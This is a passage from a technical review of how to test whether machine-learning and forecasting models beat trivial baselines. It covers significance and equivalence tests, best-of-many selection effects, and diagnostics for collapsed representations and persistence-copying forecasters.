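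A significant improvement over the baseline also doesn't show that a model uses its input. For the earlier collapsed model that always predicts 11, the differential against the training mean averages 3 with a standard deviation of 4, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic on 100 independent cases is 7.5. The Clark–West statistic is also large. With the test mean as the baseline instead, the average of f is twice the covariance between the forecasts and the outcomes, which is exactly 0 for any constant forecast.

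### The best of many attempts

Developers usually try several designs, settings or prompts and report the best result. If ten random guessers each answer the 100 four-choice questions, the probability that at least one gets 33 or more right is 1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁰, or 37%. So if the model that just passed the exact test was the best of ten, its score could easily be due to chance.

Yauney and Mimno use the expected score of the best of t random guessers as a baseline. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, then the best of t independent guessers gets at most k right with probability F(k)ᵗ, and the expected score follows from this distribution. On 100 yes/no questions, it is 50% for one guesser, 57.5% for the best of ten and about 64% for the best of 200. To be significant at the 5% level, a single attempt needs 59 right answers, while the best of 200 needs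 68. On 1,000 questions, the expected best score stays below 57.5% even with 10,000 attempts.

They applied this to six small language models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 prompts for each combination of model, task and number of worked examples in the prompt. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 combinations. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat the expected best score from as many random guessers as there were prompts. When a separate test set was available, this stronger baseline was also better at predicting whether the chosen prompt would beat chance on that set.

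This baseline may be too strict when the attempts resemble one another, because the best of 200 similar prompts is likely to benefit less from luck than the best of 200 independent guessers. It can also be too lenient when the answers are unbalanced and always giving the same answer scores higher than the baseline.

Forecasting models' scores don't have a known distribution like guessers' scores do, so White's reality check, published in 2000, estimates one from the data. Let d̄ₖ be model k's average improvement over the baseline on T dates. The statistic is the largest value of √T × d̄ₖ among all the models. The evaluator then creates thousands of artificial test periods by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement. The blocks preserve the correlation between neighbouring dates, and using the same dates for every model preserves the correlation between similar models.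 In each artificial period, the evaluator subtracts the original d̄ₖ from model k's new average, which makes every model equal to the baseline on average, then multiplies the difference by √T and records the largest result. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which this result is at least as large as the original statistic.

Treating every model as equal to the baseline lets a developer hide a good model by adding enough bad ones, because a model that is far worse than the baseline, but erratic, will sometimes have the largest value in the artificial periods. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) divides each improvement by its standard error and no longer treats clearly inferior models as equal to the baseline. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues describe later extensions in *Forecasting* (2020), including versions for several forecast ranges at once. All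 these tests require the results of every model the developer tried, including the abandoned ones.

Leaderboards raise a related problem, because readers compare every model with every other. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the 15 tests will produce 0.75 false alarms on average even when all six models are equally good. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for language-model evaluations, applies this correction to all pairs, including those that the user doesn't plan to report. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their order are sound only after pairing by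 question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Tasks that share data

Benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks. GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark similar to fev-bench, has 97 test cases, but they come from only 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency. Of these combinations, 34 have one test case each and the other 21 have three, for short, medium and long forecasts of the same data. A model that suits a dataset will probably do well on all three forecasts, so the 97 cases provide less evidence than 97 unrelated ones would.

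Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, used a clustered bootstrap to compare a standard transformer with three leading forecasting models. They resampled the benchmark's 55 combinations with replacement, keeping each combination's cases together. They drew the 34 single and 21 triple combinations separately so that every sample had the same make-up as the benchmark. For each sample, they calculated the ratio of the two models' overall errors on the same cases. They drew 10,000 samples and took the middle 95% of the ratios as the interval.

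| Rival model | Ratio of MASE (95% interval) | Ratio of CRPS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.013 (0.987 to 1.041) | 0.995 (0.965 to 1.022) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.003 (0.977 to 1.032) | 0.985 (0.958 to 1.012) |
| Timer-S1 | 1.020 (0.982 to 1.062) | 0.995 (0.963 to 1.031) |

*(A ratio below 1 favours the standard transformer. CRPS is an error measure for forecasts of a whole range of possible values.)*

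All six intervals include 1. They reflect uncertainty about which tasks a benchmark happens to contain, but not variation between training runs, because Wen and colleagues trained the full-size model only once. They also did not adjust the intervals for making six comparisons.

Questions for language models form clusters too, for example when several refer to the same passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought paired comparisons and clustered standard errors to the attention of people who run such evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the procedure finds no difference where none exists. It cites Wang (2025), who separated the noise due to the choice of questions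 from the noise in a model's answers, and Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A nominal 95% confidence interval would then contain the true value only 57 to 76% of the time.

### When the test finds no difference

Wen and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer can match the leading models. An interval that includes 1 doesn't establish that, since on a very small benchmark the interval would include 1 for almost any two models. The width of the interval matters more. The transformer's MASE could plausibly be anywhere from 2% lower to 6% higher than Timer-S1's.

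A power calculation, done before the test, shows how likely it is to detect a real difference. The exact test at the start of this section needs 33 right answers out of 100. A model that truly knows enough to get 30% right would reach that score only 29% of the time, so a failure would say little about it. For two models on the same questions, Kübler and colleagues give the power of a one-sided test as

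power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/p))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, δ is the true difference in accuracy, N is the number of questions and p is the share on which only one model is right. If the models differ by 1 point and disagree on 10% of 1,000 questions, the power is 26%. Raising it to 80% takes about 6,200 questions. Questions that both models always get right, or always get wrong, add cost but no power.

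To show that two models are about equally good, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin m in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at least +m, and the other that it is at most −m. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. With a margin of 5%, five of the six comparisons in the table would pass, since even their wider 95% intervals fit inside it. The MASE comparison with Timer-S1 might not. But Wen and colleagues did not set a margin beforehand, and an evaluator who sets one after seeing the intervals can choose it to get either result.

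Two results can differ significantly and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether language models do equally well in both languages. A paired test found a significant difference for four of 12 models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The models count as equally good in both languages only if the reader accepts a margin that wide.

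Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance, and none came with the question-by-question results that would let a reader test it. Singh also calculates how many questions such a claim needs when the true difference is zero:

n = p × ((1.645 + 0.84)/m)²

In 1,707 comparisons from public records, the median share of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly was 12%. With that share and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 1,855 questions, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

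These figures seem too low for the 80% power that Singh states. The value 0.84 is correct for a single one-sided test, but an equivalence claim needs two such tests to succeed, and at this sample size both succeed only 60% of the time. For 80% power the value should be 1.28, which increases every sample size by 39% and brings this example to about 2,570 questions. If the true difference isn't zero, even more questions are needed.

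An evaluator can use the same approach to show that a trained model is not usefully better than a constant. The margin is then the smallest improvement worth having, and one test is enough because it doesn't matter how much worse the model is than the constant. The result doesn't prove that the model is degenerate, because the test compares only scores. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

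## Telling a collapsed model from one that is merely inaccurate

An evaluator who finds that a model does no better than a constant may conclude that it has collapsed, so that it gives much the same answer whatever the input. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The model scores no better than the constant on the test cases.
2. A model that had learned something about the target from its input would score better.
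3. So the model has learned nothing about the target from its input.
4. A model that has learned nothing about the target gives the same answer every time.
5. So the model has collapsed.

A model can score no better than a constant baseline without having collapsed, even when the low score isn't just bad luck on a small test. Its answers may vary but be unrelated to the target, for example when a network has memorised its training examples and reacts to irrelevant details in new ones. A model can also learn a good deal about the target and still not beat a constant, because bad calibration can worsen its score as much as that information improves it.

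### Three forecasters with zero skill

Suppose three forecasters are competing on squared error, with the mean outcome as the baseline. One always forecasts the mean. An overconfident forecaster has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, but the forecasts vary 1.2 times as much as the outcomes do. A biased forecaster also has a correlation of 0.6 and varies 0.6 times as much as the outcomes, but is too high by 0.6 standard deviations on average. By Murphy's decomposition, skill is the squared correlation minus a penalty for the wrong spread and a penalty for bias:

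constant: 0 − 0 − 0 = 0

overconfident: 0.6² − (0.6 − 1.2)² − 0² = 0

biased: 0.6² − (0.6 − 0.6)² − 0.6² = 0

Only the constant has collapsed. Recalibration can repair the other two. The evaluator takes some separate cases, fits the line

outcome ≈ a + b × forecast

and uses it to correct new forecasts. The best slope is b = r(s/u), where r is the correlation and s and u are the standard deviations of the outcomes and the forecasts. For the overconfident forecaster b is 0.5, which halves every departure from the mean. For the biased forecaster b is 1, and the correction just subtracts the bias. Both then have a skill of 0.36, or about 0.35 if the line comes from only 100 cases. Recalibrating the constant only produces another constant.

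A small sample is enough to tell these forecasters apart. With 40 independent cases, chance would produce a correlation as strong as 0.6 less than once in 10,000 trials. A correlation near 0 is weaker evidence that a forecaster is useless, because forecasts can be related to outcomes by a curve that a straight line doesn't fit. Köppen's method, which compares what happened after different forecasts, can also detect relationships like these.

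### Checks on the answers

Several checks look at the model's answers directly instead of inferring collapse from its score.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of predictions across inputs | Constant or nearly constant answers | Copying, and variation unrelated to the target |
| Case-by-case agreement with a baseline | A model that follows that rule, even if its answers vary | Rules that the evaluator did not try |
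| Error after shuffling the inputs | Answers unrelated to the target | Copying, because a copied value also stops matching |
| Entropy of the answers | The same few answers to almost everything | Random guessing |
| Time lag of the best match | Copies of an earlier value | Constants, and whether a better forecast was possible |

All of these tests for collapse need the most detailed output available. If a classifier gives tornado probabilities of 28% and 0.9%, like Finley's restated forecasts, and predicts a tornado only above 50%, it labels every case "no" even though its probabilities vary.

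A nearly flat forecast may be as good as any when the target is hard to predict, as stock returns are. Wan and colleagues argue that when a well-fitted model trained on squared error gives flat forecasts for a clearly predictable target, the likely cause is the optimisation, the regularisation or the preprocessing. A simple baseline can show whether the target is predictable. If a linear regression explains 30% of the variance on new data, a network whose predictions have a twentieth of the outcomes' spread has probably gone wrong. The evaluator should measure the spread before any recalibration, because recalibration could hide the problem.

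D is the scaled distance between a model's answers and a rule's. When the rule is to predict the mean outcome, D is 1.44 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.72 for the biased one, both well above a tolerance of 0.05. But the evaluator needs to try more than one rule, because comparing a model only with the mean would miss a collapse to persistence, the rule that repeats the last value. Persistence forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, so a model that copies the last value has a D of 1 when compared with the mean and 0 when compared with persistence.

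**Shuffled inputs.** A model that uses its input should do worse when the evaluator gives each case the input of another case chosen at random. The expected squared error rises by 2rus, twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, because shuffling removes that covariance and changes nothing else. In units of the outcome variance, all three forecasters have an error of 1 before shuffling. Afterward, the constant forecaster still has an error of 1, while the overconfident one has 2.44 and the biased one 1.72.

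Shuffling only part of the input tests whether the model uses that part. *UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) tested two world models, networks that predict how a situation will change in response to actions. Each model had to predict whether a hidden velocity would be positive five steps later, given past observations and a list of planned actions.

| Actions supplied | New model | Recurrent network |
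|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.0% | 53.0% |
| None | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| Shuffled | 68.5% | 53.0% |
| Wrong | 63.9% | 53.0% |

The recurrent network had about as many parameters as the new model and the same training objective. All three trained copies answered "not positive" in all 500 test cases, under every condition, which was right 265 times. The task was not too hard for such networks, since recurrent networks trained directly on the question got 94 to 96% right with the correct actions. In a larger version of the failed network, a linear classifier recovered the answer with 87% accuracy from representations of the real future observations, but with only 48% accuracy after the predictor had run forward without new observations. So the encoder's representations contained the information, but the predictor did not preserve it.

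Partial shuffling can create combinations of inputs that never occur together in real data, so an increase in error needs cautious interpretation. The model may do badly because the cases are strange.

**Entropy.** If pₐ is the share of cases that receive answer a, the entropy of the answers is

H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ

The failed recurrent network's predictions have an entropy of 0 bits, while the correct answers have 0.997. Low entropy isn't suspicious when the outcomes also have low entropy. Finley's forecasts had only 0.22 bits, but the tornadoes had 0.13. A model can also have high entropy without having learned anything, since random guessing among four options gives the maximum of 2 bits. Entropy is most useful as a quick check on multiple-choice answers, where a model that always picks the same letter is easy to spot.

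Copying in a time series can be detected by correlating the forecasts with the actual series shifted by different numbers of steps. A persistence forecast repeats the latest value, so its correlation with the series one step earlier is 1. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) applies this check to a model that grades landfill emissions, comparing the grades with 89 days of residents' complaints. The correlation was 0.71 with complaints on the same day, 0.54 with those of the day before and 0.59 with those of the day after. The model was therefore probably not repeating yesterday's complaints, although daily totals can't reveal a delay of a few hours.

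Checking several lags matters because, as *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) points out, two series can have no correlation at lag zero even when one completely determines the other. Two identical waves a quarter of a cycle apart are an example. But a model whose forecasts correlate most strongly with yesterday's value isn't necessarily bad. The best mixture of persistence and climatology has a correlation of 1 with that value, and for some series no forecast is better.

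### Nearly inactive networks in a protein study

Whether a network counts as collapsed depends heavily on the cut-off for "constant", as the amylase experiment by Nagarsekar and colleagues shows. Its selection rule, based on low internal activity, kept choosing nearly dead networks. Over the 20 repetitions, the median test error was 2.54 for the networks with the lowest validation error and 1.145 for those with the lowest activity.

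Nagarsekar and colleagues counted a network as constant if its predictions had a standard deviation below 10⁻⁶, compared with about 1 for the training targets. By this definition, 24% of the networks were constant. Removing them made no difference because the activity rule then selected networks with a spread of about 10⁻⁵ and 96% of their units dead. A cut-off of 1% of the targets' spread would have counted those as constant too. Removing networks with more than half their units dead did work, cutting the rule's advantage from 1.39 to 0.36 (p = 0.11).

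Counting dead units can also mislead. On another protein task, Hydrophobic Core, 30% of the networks had more than half their units dead, but none gave constant predictions. The activity rule's median pick had just over half its units dead and did about as well as the network chosen by validation error, and both were clearly better than always predicting the training mean. A network can apparently lose many units and still make useful predictions, so dead units are a reason to check the predictions but aren't enough to show that the network has collapsed.

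The networks with the lowest validation error on amylase failed without collapsing. None of them gave constant predictions, but their squared error was more than twice that of predicting the training mean, a skill of about −1.2. After the clean-up, the rank correlation between their predictions and the variants' true fitness averaged only 0.01, so recalibration could not have made them useful. The collapsed networks scored better, although they couldn't tell good variants from bad ones either.

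### Why the training loss can't reveal collapse

Many networks produce outputs that an evaluator cannot compare with a correct answer. A self-supervised encoder, for example, returns a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers for use in other tasks. A low training loss does not rule out collapse, because when the network produces its own targets, an encoder that returns the same vector for every input can have the lowest possible loss.

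Radha and Goktas point out that a healthy network and a collapsed one can have almost identical loss curves even when the loss includes a penalty against collapse, because common penalties settle near a fixed value once the network satisfies them.

The loss may even fall rapidly while the representations lose variation. *JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns from demonstrations to predict both the next actions and the representation of the camera image 0.2 seconds later. In four short training runs, the loss on the image predictions fell by 97.7% in the first 1,000 steps. Over the same steps, every run crossed the researchers' preset threshold for low rank, with 95% of the variation in just 32 directions. The variation later partly recovered.

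### Measuring variation in representations

Effective rank is the usual measure of how many directions the vectors vary in. Following the definition in *IConE* (2026), the evaluator runs the network on N inputs, stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix and subtracts the average row. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of this matrix measure the variation along perpendicular directions. Then

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

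effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.9. Applying the formula to the covariance matrix instead squares each singular value, up to a common factor, and lowers the second figure to 1.2. Effective ranks are therefore comparable only when researchers calculate them the same way. *IdEst* (2026) adds that the maximum effective rank depends on the length of the vectors, which makes comparisons between architectures unreliable.

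The formula's more serious weakness is that it ignores how large the variation is. The cosine similarity between different inputs' vectors does reflect this. It is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If all the vectors have the same length, their average similarity over all pairs is 1 − f, where f is the share of their total squared length that comes from differences between inputs. *SADL* reports all three measures for a world model trained on four control tasks, with ten training runs for each version.

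| Network | Share of variation, f | Average similarity | Effective rank | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01% | 0.999 | 33.2 | 21.5% |
| No penalty | below 0.0001% | 1.000 | 69.4 | 24.1% |
| Standard penalty on the output | 3.3% | 0.967 | 14.5 | 31.9% |
| Extra penalty on the encoder | 98.6% | 0.012 | 52.7 | 65.0% |

*(Measured after one pass through the training data.)*

The networks with no penalty have the highest effective rank, although all ten collapsed completely. Their vectors differ only by rounding errors, which point in every direction. With the standard penalty, five of the ten runs had collapsed by the end of training. The top row shows that the vectors were nearly identical before training began. In this system, training mostly failed to create variation, so an evaluator who assumed that something had destroyed it would look for the wrong fault.

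Effective rank should also be computed on held-out data. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes a text model whose effective rank collapsed to 1.57 on validation data while rising to about 500 on the training data.

A high rank doesn't mean that a network is good, either. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) finds that rank-type measures indicated representation quality only in self-supervised networks. This fits with neural collapse, in which a good classifier discards variation it doesn't need.

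### When rank and probes disagree

A linear probe tests whether a representation contains a particular piece of information. The evaluator freezes the network, fits a linear regression or classifier to predict a known property from the network's vectors, and scores the predictions on held-out cases. The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful one could learn the task by itself.

Radha and Goktas compared the two diagnostics on several joint-embedding models, in which a predictor is trained to match the encoder's vector for a future observation. They counted a run as failed if the probe recovered the hidden velocity with an R² below 0.05 or if the effective rank was below 2. Their new model and one kind of recurrent network passed both tests. Another kind, the GRU, failed mainly on rank, while a plain feed-forward network had an R² near zero even though its rank was not low.

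The feed-forward network's vectors still varied in several directions, which suggests that they had not collapsed, but they didn't contain the velocity in a form that a linear probe could read. Radha and Goktas treat the probe's near-zero R² as direct evidence of collapse, but this repeats the argument from zero skill, using the probe's score instead of the model's. The probe result does show that the representation is a poor basis for predicting velocity, which may be all a developer needs to know.

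Effective rank and the probe disagree because effective rank counts directions of variation, whether or not they are meaningful, while the probe tests for one property. The probe can find that property in a direction with very little variation, because the regression can give that direction a large weight.

*JEPA Policy* includes a case of low rank with plenty of information. Removing the part of the loss that rewards correct actions lowered the effective rank from 181 to 24 and raised the average similarity between inputs from 0.02 to 0.92. But the predictor then picked the correct future image out of 256 candidates 97.6% of the time, up from 52.5%. The remaining differences were small but consistent, and a target that varies in few directions is easier to predict. This was a single training run on one task, but it shows that answers can still depend on the input after a strong contraction.

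A network can also pass both checks and fail completely. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) divided 57,903 scientific papers into parts such as the claim, the method and the result. They hid one part of each paper and trained a network to predict its representation from the other parts. A linear probe identified a paper's field with 87% accuracy, and the effective rank was between 18 and 47. Rabby and Auer then used each prediction to search the whole collection for the hidden part. They scored the search in bits, with 0 for a random ordering and 14.4 for a perfect one. The network scored 0.00, while averaging the features of the visible parts, with no training, scored 14.28. The visible parts therefore contained enough information to find the hidden part.

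The network had learned which type of part was missing, but almost nothing about which paper it came from. Differences between papers made up 86% of the variance in its inputs but only 0.4% in its trained representations. A rule that returns one fixed vector for each type of part reproduces this behaviour, so the network is degenerate even though its output isn't constant. Rabby and Auer prove that such a rule has the lowest possible loss, but a solution that identifies every paper has the same loss, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart.

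The effective rank looked healthy partly because it was computed on the wrong vectors. The predictions the network used for searching had an effective rank of only 1.9. The probe tested for the paper's field, which a representation can reveal without identifying the paper. Both checks would have been more useful if they had covered the vectors and information the search needed.

### World models that failed only in use

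A model can also become useless for its purpose while every measurement on recorded data improves. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained world models on 872 recordings of people playing LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently on a pad. To play, a planner tried hundreds of action sequences inside the model at each step and carried out the first action of the best one. The researchers saved each model 100 times during training and had the planner play 20 games with each saved version.

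In five of eight training runs with identical code, the planner's scores collapsed while the validation loss kept improving. In one run, the smoothed score peaked at 153 after 310 of the 500 epochs and collapsed after epoch 380. In a comparison of five runs, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best final score, 189. None of eight runs on Reacher, a robot-arm task, collapsed.

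"Collapse" here means a fall in the score. These models do not seem to have given the same output for every input, because their predictions on the recorded games kept improving, which constant predictions could not do. They would probably have passed a check for constant output.

Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign that needed only the model and the recordings. They calculated 108 summary statistics for 17 training runs, and none passed a test that corrected for the number of statistics tried. The most promising one had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in those runs, but −0.17 and −0.09 with two measures of the outcome in 12 new runs. An earlier version of their paper had proposed their own statistic as a predictor, based on a single run, but they withdrew that claim. Even the random seed didn't determine the outcome, since the same seed and settings gave a final score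 of −32 on one type of graphics card and 158 on another.

They did not find the cause. They suggest that measurements on recorded games may not reveal it, because the score falls over hundreds of steps in which the planner chooses its own actions. They advise setting aside a small budget for testing saved models in the actual game.

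## Time-series models against the naive forecast

In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared several leading models of exchange rates with a random walk, which forecasts that the rate will stay where it is. The models generally did no better over horizons of up to a year. Meese and Rogoff had even given the economic models the actual later values of inputs such as interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

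In 2022, *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* by Ailing Zeng and colleagues compared five Transformers designed to forecast hundreds of steps ahead with one-layer linear models, which compute each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. The linear models had lower errors on nine standard datasets, often by a wide margin. On the exchange-rate dataset, the Transformers also did worse than the trivial baseline of repeating the last value.

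PatchTST, a Transformer that appeared later in 2022, overtook the linear models on the same benchmarks. Its inputs are short blocks of neighbouring values, called patches, instead of single values. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes patches as standard in today's large forecasting models, most of which are Transformers. On financial prices, however, little seems to have changed since Meese and Rogoff.

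### Forecasting the S&P 500

In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. They trained models on data from January 2006 to September 2021 and tested them on the 966 trading days up to July 2025. The inputs were the latest close, five economic series such as unemployment and expected volatility, and three indicators that traders calculate from past prices.

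They fitted five linear regressions and 24 designs of recurrent network, a type of network that reads a series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Half the designs were LSTMs, which have gates that control what the memory keeps. They trained each design 30 times, producing 720 networks in all.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error (index points) | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
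| Persistence | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 |
| Worst linear regression | 55.19 | 0.9971 |
| Best plain recurrent design | 53.97 | 0.9972 |
| Best LSTM design | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Worst recurrent design | 58.79 | 0.9967 |

*(Figures for networks are averages over 30 training runs.)*

No regression or network design beat persistence on average. The regressions probably lost mainly because relationships from the training years did not carry over to a period in which the index rose far above its earlier levels. Sitaula and Opitz suggest that estimating the coefficients added noise, but that can't fully explain the result. In stable conditions, fitting nine useless predictors on about 3,800 days should raise the mean squared error by roughly 0.2%, but the ordinary regression's error was 6% above persistence's.

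Sitaula and Opitz then averaged the forecasts of ten networks for each of the two best designs and compared these ensembles with persistence in a Diebold–Mariano test. The LSTM ensemble had an error of 53.90 (p = 0.18) and the plain recurrent ensemble 53.71 (p = 0.25), so neither was significantly worse than persistence. They conclude that the test period is too short to establish a difference. It is still long enough to rule out a large improvement, because the reported statistics imply a 95% interval for mean squared error from 1.3% below persistence to 6.9% above it for the LSTM ensemble, and from 1.5% below to 5.6% above for the plain recurrent ensemble.

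Other studies of this task have reported much larger gains, and Sitaula and Opitz trace them to three practices. One is to report only the best of many training runs, which they estimate lowers the error by 1 to 3 points. In their own experiment, the best of 180 single-layer plain networks had an error of 52.99, so a researcher who published only that run could have claimed to beat persistence. Another is to leave persistence out of the comparison. Without it, an LSTM with an error of 54 looks like progress over a plain network at 56.

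The third practice, smoothing the test prices before scoring the forecasts, has the largest effect, which they estimate at 10 to 20 points. Suppose the target is the average of the latest five closes. Four of the five closes in tomorrow's average are already known, and a forecaster can substitute today's close for the fifth. The error is then a fifth of tomorrow's price change, or about 11 points on this index. Persistence, which repeats today's five-day average, has an error of about 24 points if daily changes are independent. The forecaster appears to beat persistence by 55% while knowing nothing about tomorrow's price, so adding a baseline doesn't correct for the smoothing. Published studies usually smooth with wavelets, which can also mix later prices into the target.

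Sitaula and Opitz say that together these practices can lower the reported error from about 55 points to 34, but they give no experiment that measures the combined effect.

### Why a copied series looks accurate

All the correlations in the table are above 0.99, including that of persistence, which contains no information about the next day's change. If the index level has a standard deviation of s over the test period and a typical (root-mean-square) daily change of δ, the correlation between the series and a copy of itself one day late is about

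r = 1 − δ²/(2s²)

With δ = 53.16, the reported correlation of 0.9973 implies that s is about 720 points. The correlation is high because the index changed much more over four years than it did on any one day.

A plot of forecasts against outcomes is convincing for the same reason. On a 15-centimetre-wide chart of 966 days, a one-day delay shifts the line by 0.16 millimetres, which is too small to see.

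Subtracting today's close from both the forecast and the outcome reveals the weakness. Every error stays the same, but the task is now to predict the change, which persistence always predicts to be zero. On this scale, the best recurrent design has a skill of about −0.03 and the best regression −0.06.

The networks probably did little more than repeat the last closing value. The plain recurrent ensemble's mean squared error was 58.5 higher than the naive forecast's. If the ensemble's departures from the last close were unrelated to the next day's movement, that excess equals their average squared size. A typical departure would then be about 8 points, on an index that ended the period above 6,000.

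Du (2019), in *Improving LSTM Neural Networks for Better Short-Term Wind Power Predictions*, found the same behaviour in an LSTM that forecast a wind farm's output five minutes ahead. When Du plotted a short stretch of the forecasts as steps, they followed the actual output one step late. Du measures this with a "naive ratio":

naive ratio = (error of the forecasts) / (error after moving the forecasts one step earlier)

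The ratio is 0 for a perfect forecast and infinite for a perfect copy of the previous value. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts are closer to the previous value than to the value they were meant to predict.

| Forecast | Average error (% of capacity) | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.45 | infinite |
| LSTM, past output only | 2.41 | 1.15 |
| LSTM with weather forecasts, compressed | 1.13 | 1.35 |
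| Best modified LSTM with weather forecasts | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The first LSTM had a moderate ratio and was much less accurate than the rule it partly imitated. Adding compressed weather forecasts halved its error but made it look more like a copy. The ratio therefore can't replace a comparison of errors. On a true random walk, even the best possible forecast has an infinite ratio. Du's best network had a lower error and depended less on the last value, but Du chose the networks' settings by their performance on test data, which may have made their results look better than they should.

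### Pretrained forecasting models

The strongest forecasting models today are time-series foundation models, large networks trained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. On average they easily beat the seasonal naive forecast. Meyer and colleagues, who developed the t0 models, compiled these results in September 2026.

| Model | GIFT-Eval: MASE relative to seasonal naive | GIFT-Eval: CRPS relative to seasonal naive | fev-bench skill |
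|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (Google) | 0.667 | 0.456 | 48.7% |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 0.698 | 0.485 | 47.3% |
| t0-beta | 0.687 | 0.474 | 46.7% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.697 | 0.478 | 45.5% |
| Sundial | 0.750 | 0.559 | 33.4% |
| Seasonal naive | 1 | 1 | 0% |

On GIFT-Eval, the point forecasts of TimesFM-3 have errors a third smaller than those of the seasonal naive forecast. TIME is a newer benchmark with data from 2020 to 2025, which its developers chose to be outside public training collections. All 13 models that Meyer and colleagues list there also beat the seasonal naive forecast, with relative MASE between 0.64 and 0.76. These scores are averages, so they can include tasks on which a model does worse than the naive forecast. On fev-bench, the seasonal naive forecast still wins about 13% of its comparisons with other methods.

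A model doesn't need training on time series to do well on fev-bench. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a general model for tabular data that forecasts by treating each series as a regression on calendar and seasonal features. The model ranked sixth of 29 methods, which suggests that regular cycles account for much of the forecasting skill achievable on the benchmark.

Meyer and colleagues omit classical statistical methods from their tables and say that pretrained models systematically outperform them. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) found more mixed results in *Foundation or Formula?*. They generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes at four lengths, because few public datasets are absent from every model's training data. Each method forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and a classical method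 did in the other 20.

TimesFM-3 was the safest choice at this range because its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. The worst ratio was 2.22 for AutoARIMA, a classical method that predicts from recent values and errors, and 5.65 for the seasonal naive forecast. At 25 to 48 steps ahead, AutoARIMA had a smaller worst ratio than TimesFM-3.

Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not significant. TimesFM-3 significantly beat only the seasonal naive forecast. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition, TimesFM-3 performed about as well as the entries that finished fifth to seventh. These results make it hard to claim that pretrained models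 have surpassed classical methods in accuracy, although pretrained models need no fitting to each new series.

### Series that are mostly zeros

One of the nine simulated processes was intermittent demand, such as sales of a spare part that customers buy only occasionally. About 70% of its values were zero. Always forecasting zero did better than TimesFM-3, with a MASE between 0.67 and 0.72 depending on the length of the series, against 0.68 to 0.78 for TimesFM-3. Comparing TimesFM-3 only with the best general-purpose classical method would make it look successful, because its MASE was 22 to 27% lower.

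The median minimizes absolute error, and for such a series it is usually zero. A shop that ordered by these forecasts would keep running out of stock. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the average of TimesFM-3's nine predicted quantiles instead of its median, the squared error was about the same as that of forecasting the historical mean. In this simulation each period's demand was independent of the past, so there was nothing more to learn. Real demand may have patterns that a model could use.

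Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, looked for such patterns in five real datasets. They asked which of the next 64 days or hours would contain any activity, which matters when scheduling a few service visits. They ranked the 64 positions by the point forecasts of 12 pretrained models. For comparison, they used a baseline that needed no training, chosen on validation data from a handful of simple rules. It was usually a seasonal profile, such as how often activity had occurred on each day of the week.

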